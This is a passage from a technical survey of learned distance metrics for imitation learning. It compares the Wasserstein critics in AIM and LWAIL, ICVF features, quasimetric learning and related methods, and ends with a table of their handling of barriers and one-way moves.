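Minimising the Wasserstein distance and maximising a discounted reward for arriving lead to the same policy when outcomes are certain, but can lead to different policies when they are not. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps and another takes either 1 or 19, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first route has the smaller Wasserstein distance (4.14 against 5.66), but the second has the higher expected discounted reward (0.52 against 0.35).

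AIM handles one-way moves less well than its metric suggests because its penalty uses the absolute value $|f(s) - f(s')|$, which limits falls in the critic's value as well as rises. If a car drives past the exit and reaches a point seven steps beyond it, the critic can value that point at most 7 below the exit, however long the way back is. In effect, the penalty measures distance as if the agent could undo every recorded move. Penalising only rises greater than 1, $f(s') - f(s) > 1$, would avoid this, because Wasserstein duality for a quasimetric requires a limit in only one direction.

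An imitation critic could use the same penalty, with the expert's states in place of the goal. But early in training, before the agent has reached the demonstration, no chain of recorded moves would connect its states to the expert's, so the penalty wouldn't limit how much the critic's values differ between them. The values near the demonstration would then depend on how the network generalises, and it may well give similar values to states with similar coordinates.

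### Features learned from random movement

LWAIL, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps the Euclidean gradient penalty but applies it to learned features. The features come from an intention-conditioned value function (ICVF), which Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine introduced in 2023. It predicts how much discounted time an agent that starts in $s$ and heads for $z$ will spend in a third state, $s_+$:

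$$V(s, s_+, z) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s_+)\right].$$

The intention is $z$, and $\pi_z$ is a policy for getting there. The network has to compute this value as a product of three parts,

$$V(s, s_+, z) = \phi(s)^\top\, T(z)\, \psi(s_+),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the current state, $\psi(s_+)$ is a list of features of the outcome, and $T(z)$ is a matrix for the intention. LWAIL needs only $\phi$ and proceeds as follows:

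1. An agent that acts at random supplies 10,000 pairs of successive states, 1 percent of the amount of experience in the later imitation stage. No actions or rewards are necessary.
2. The value function trains on these pairs. If a pair looks like progress towards $z$, it counts nine times as much as one that doesn't. This allows random movement to produce estimates for an agent that heads somewhere on purpose.
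3. LWAIL freezes $\phi$ and trains a Wasserstein critic on the features of successive states.
4. The agent practises, with a reward between 0 and 1 computed from the critic's output, while the critic continues to train.

The ground metric is now $\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert_2$. To see how a wall can affect it, let both $s_+$ and $z$ be the goal $g$ in the gridworld. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes to the goal and stays has a value of 10 at the goal itself, 9 in the cell above it, and $10 \times 0.9^{13} \approx 2.54$ at the start across the wall. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

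$$|V(s, g, g) - V(s', g, g)| \le \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s')\rVert_2\; \lVert T(g)\,\psi(g)\rVert_2.$$

The value differs by 7.46 between the two cells separated by the wall, so their features can't be arbitrarily close. It differs by only 1 between the goal and the cell above it, although both pairs are one unit apart on the map.

This sets a lower limit on the distance between features, but doesn't make it equal or even proportional to step distance. If we multiply one feature in $\phi$ by 100 and divide the matching row of $T(z)$ by 100, every value stays the same while the Euclidean distances change. So even a perfect value function only partly determines the metric, and the rest depends on details of training. Distances between raw coordinates similarly depend on whether we use metres or centimetres.

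To support the features, Yang and colleagues prove that in a nearly deterministic environment, how often a policy $\pi_z$ moves from $s$ to $s'$ is approximately a linear function of $\phi(s)$. This result concerns occupancy and doesn't establish that Euclidean distance between features measures the number of steps between states. The coefficients in the proof also depend on $s$ and $s'$, so the result is weaker than one with the same coefficients for every move.

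They tested the assumption of near-determinism by adding noise to the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1. The average score barely fell when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, but it halved at 0.5. Strong noise may make the tasks harder for any method, so we can't tell from this test how much the features contributed to the drop.

The distance is symmetric, so it can't fully represent one-way moves when either state can be the target. The value function treats the current state and the outcome differently, so it isn't symmetric, but LWAIL loses this asymmetry when it discards $\psi$ and $T$.

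The features also don't improve every method, since adding them to WDAIL lowered its average score from 89.9 to 53.0.

### Distances with a direction built in

Quasimetric learning aims at step distance itself and keeps its direction. Wang and colleagues use a network in two parts. An encoder turns each state into features, and a second part computes a distance from the two sets of features with a formula that always obeys the triangle inequality. A simple formula of this kind is

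$$d(x, y) = \sum_k \max(y_k - x_k,\, 0).$$

If the foot of a ledge has features $(0, 0)$ and the top has $(20, -1)$, the distance is 20 going up and 1 coming down.

Building the triangle inequality into the formula also avoids having to check it separately for every ordered triple of states. A set of 10,000 states has a trillion such triples. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025), which learns the smallest number of actions needed to get from one state to another, uses a quasimetric formula for this reason.

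Training then pushes states apart while holding neighbours together:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[d_\theta(s, g)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\theta(s, s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded move from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

Training pushes states as far apart as it can while keeping the distance across each recorded move to at most 1. The recorded route around the six-cell wall takes 13 moves, so the triangle inequality limits the distance to 13. If no shorter recorded route exists, training can raise the distance to that limit. The limit applies only in the direction of the recorded move, so driving past an exit doesn't make the return trip short. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* states that this objective recovers the exact shortest-path cost if moves are deterministic and the data covers enough transitions and pairs of states.

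Both conditions matter. If the data doesn't include the gap in the wall, no recorded move limits the distance between the two sides, and it grows to whatever maximum the program allows. The trip then looks too long, whereas Euclidean distance makes it look too short. Chance makes the learned distance too short instead. A move that succeeds one time in ten has a step distance of 10, but a single recorded success limits the learned distance to 1. TDIL's ideal discriminator has the same flaw, because it outputs 1 for any possible move, however unlikely.

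*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a successor distance, based on how much discounted time an agent can spend at the goal, so it accounts for how likely the agent is to get there. This distance is also a quasimetric, and minimising it leads to the policy with the best discounted return for reaching the goal.

Simpler methods learn the time between states from recorded behaviour, so their estimates depend on how directly that behaviour moved between them. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real future states from random ones, recovers the distance under the recorded behaviour and not the optimal distance. In the corridor from the gridworld section, for example, an agent that moved at random needed 310 steps on average to reach a cell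 ten steps away. Durugkar and colleagues tested a reward based on the agent's own travel times in their walled grid, and it didn't get the agent to the goal.

A learned distance may also be useful without being accurate. *NFTR* (2026) measures the detour from $s$ to $g$ through a waypoint $w$ as $d(s,w) + d(w,g) - d(s,g)$. The triangle inequality ensures that this value is never negative, even before training, and a small value suggests that $w$ is on the way. In an imitation reward, this could help choose which expert state to aim for, though NFTR itself is a method for reaching goals.

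### Which of these distances have reached imitation learning

Most recent work on quasimetrics trains agents to reach specified goals, but some of the techniques would transfer easily to imitation. *VLD* (2025), a navigation method, trains a quasimetric from successive camera images without action labels, which the demonstrations in many imitation problems also lack. The learned distance could replace Euclidean distance in the nearest-state reward or serve as the ground metric in PWIL.

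Imitation methods have so far made more use of simpler distances in time. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a method that trains a network to predict the time between two observations from one demonstration, then uses the distance between the agent's and the expert's features in that network as the reward. Because the network is trained only on the demonstration, its training data includes no examples of returning from a state outside it. *TimeRewarder* (2025) similarly derives a dense reward from the time between frames of passively collected videos.

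*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) also covers states the expert didn't visit. It trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states, using pairs from imagined trajectories that a learned model of the environment generates. The reward for reaching a goal is minus the predicted number of steps. This is close in form to the ideal reward, but the prediction depends on the quality of the learned model and on how directly the agent travels in the imagined trajectories.

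Like LWAIL, *Align Your Intents*, a 2024 imitation method by Bobrin and colleagues, uses ICVF features. It matches trajectories directly by optimal transport, and Yang and colleagues cite it as another successful use of these features. PW-DICE's features also contain information about the dynamics.

The table compares the exact step distance with the approximations:

| Distance | Handles barriers | Handles one-way moves | Data needed | Known failure |
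|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step distance | Yes | Yes | The full transition function | Impractical to compute in large or continuous spaces |
| TDIL (Chiang and colleagues) | Yes, if the discriminator is accurate at the wall | Yes, through reversed pairs | One demonstration and the agent's own transitions | No reward beyond two actions from the demonstration; can reject reversible moves |
| Time-step metric in AIM (Durugkar and colleagues) | Yes, once recorded moves lead round them | In the metric, but only partly in the penalty | A goal and the agent's own transitions | No limit on the critic between states that no recorded route connects |
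| LWAIL (Yang and colleagues) | Often, but without a guarantee | Not fully, because the distance is symmetric | One demonstration, 10,000 random state pairs and the agent's own transitions | The features lowered WDAIL's average from 89.9 to 53.0 |
| Quasimetric learning (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, if the data includes the way round | Yes | Transitions that cover the relevant routes | Too long where data is missing, too short where success depends on chance |
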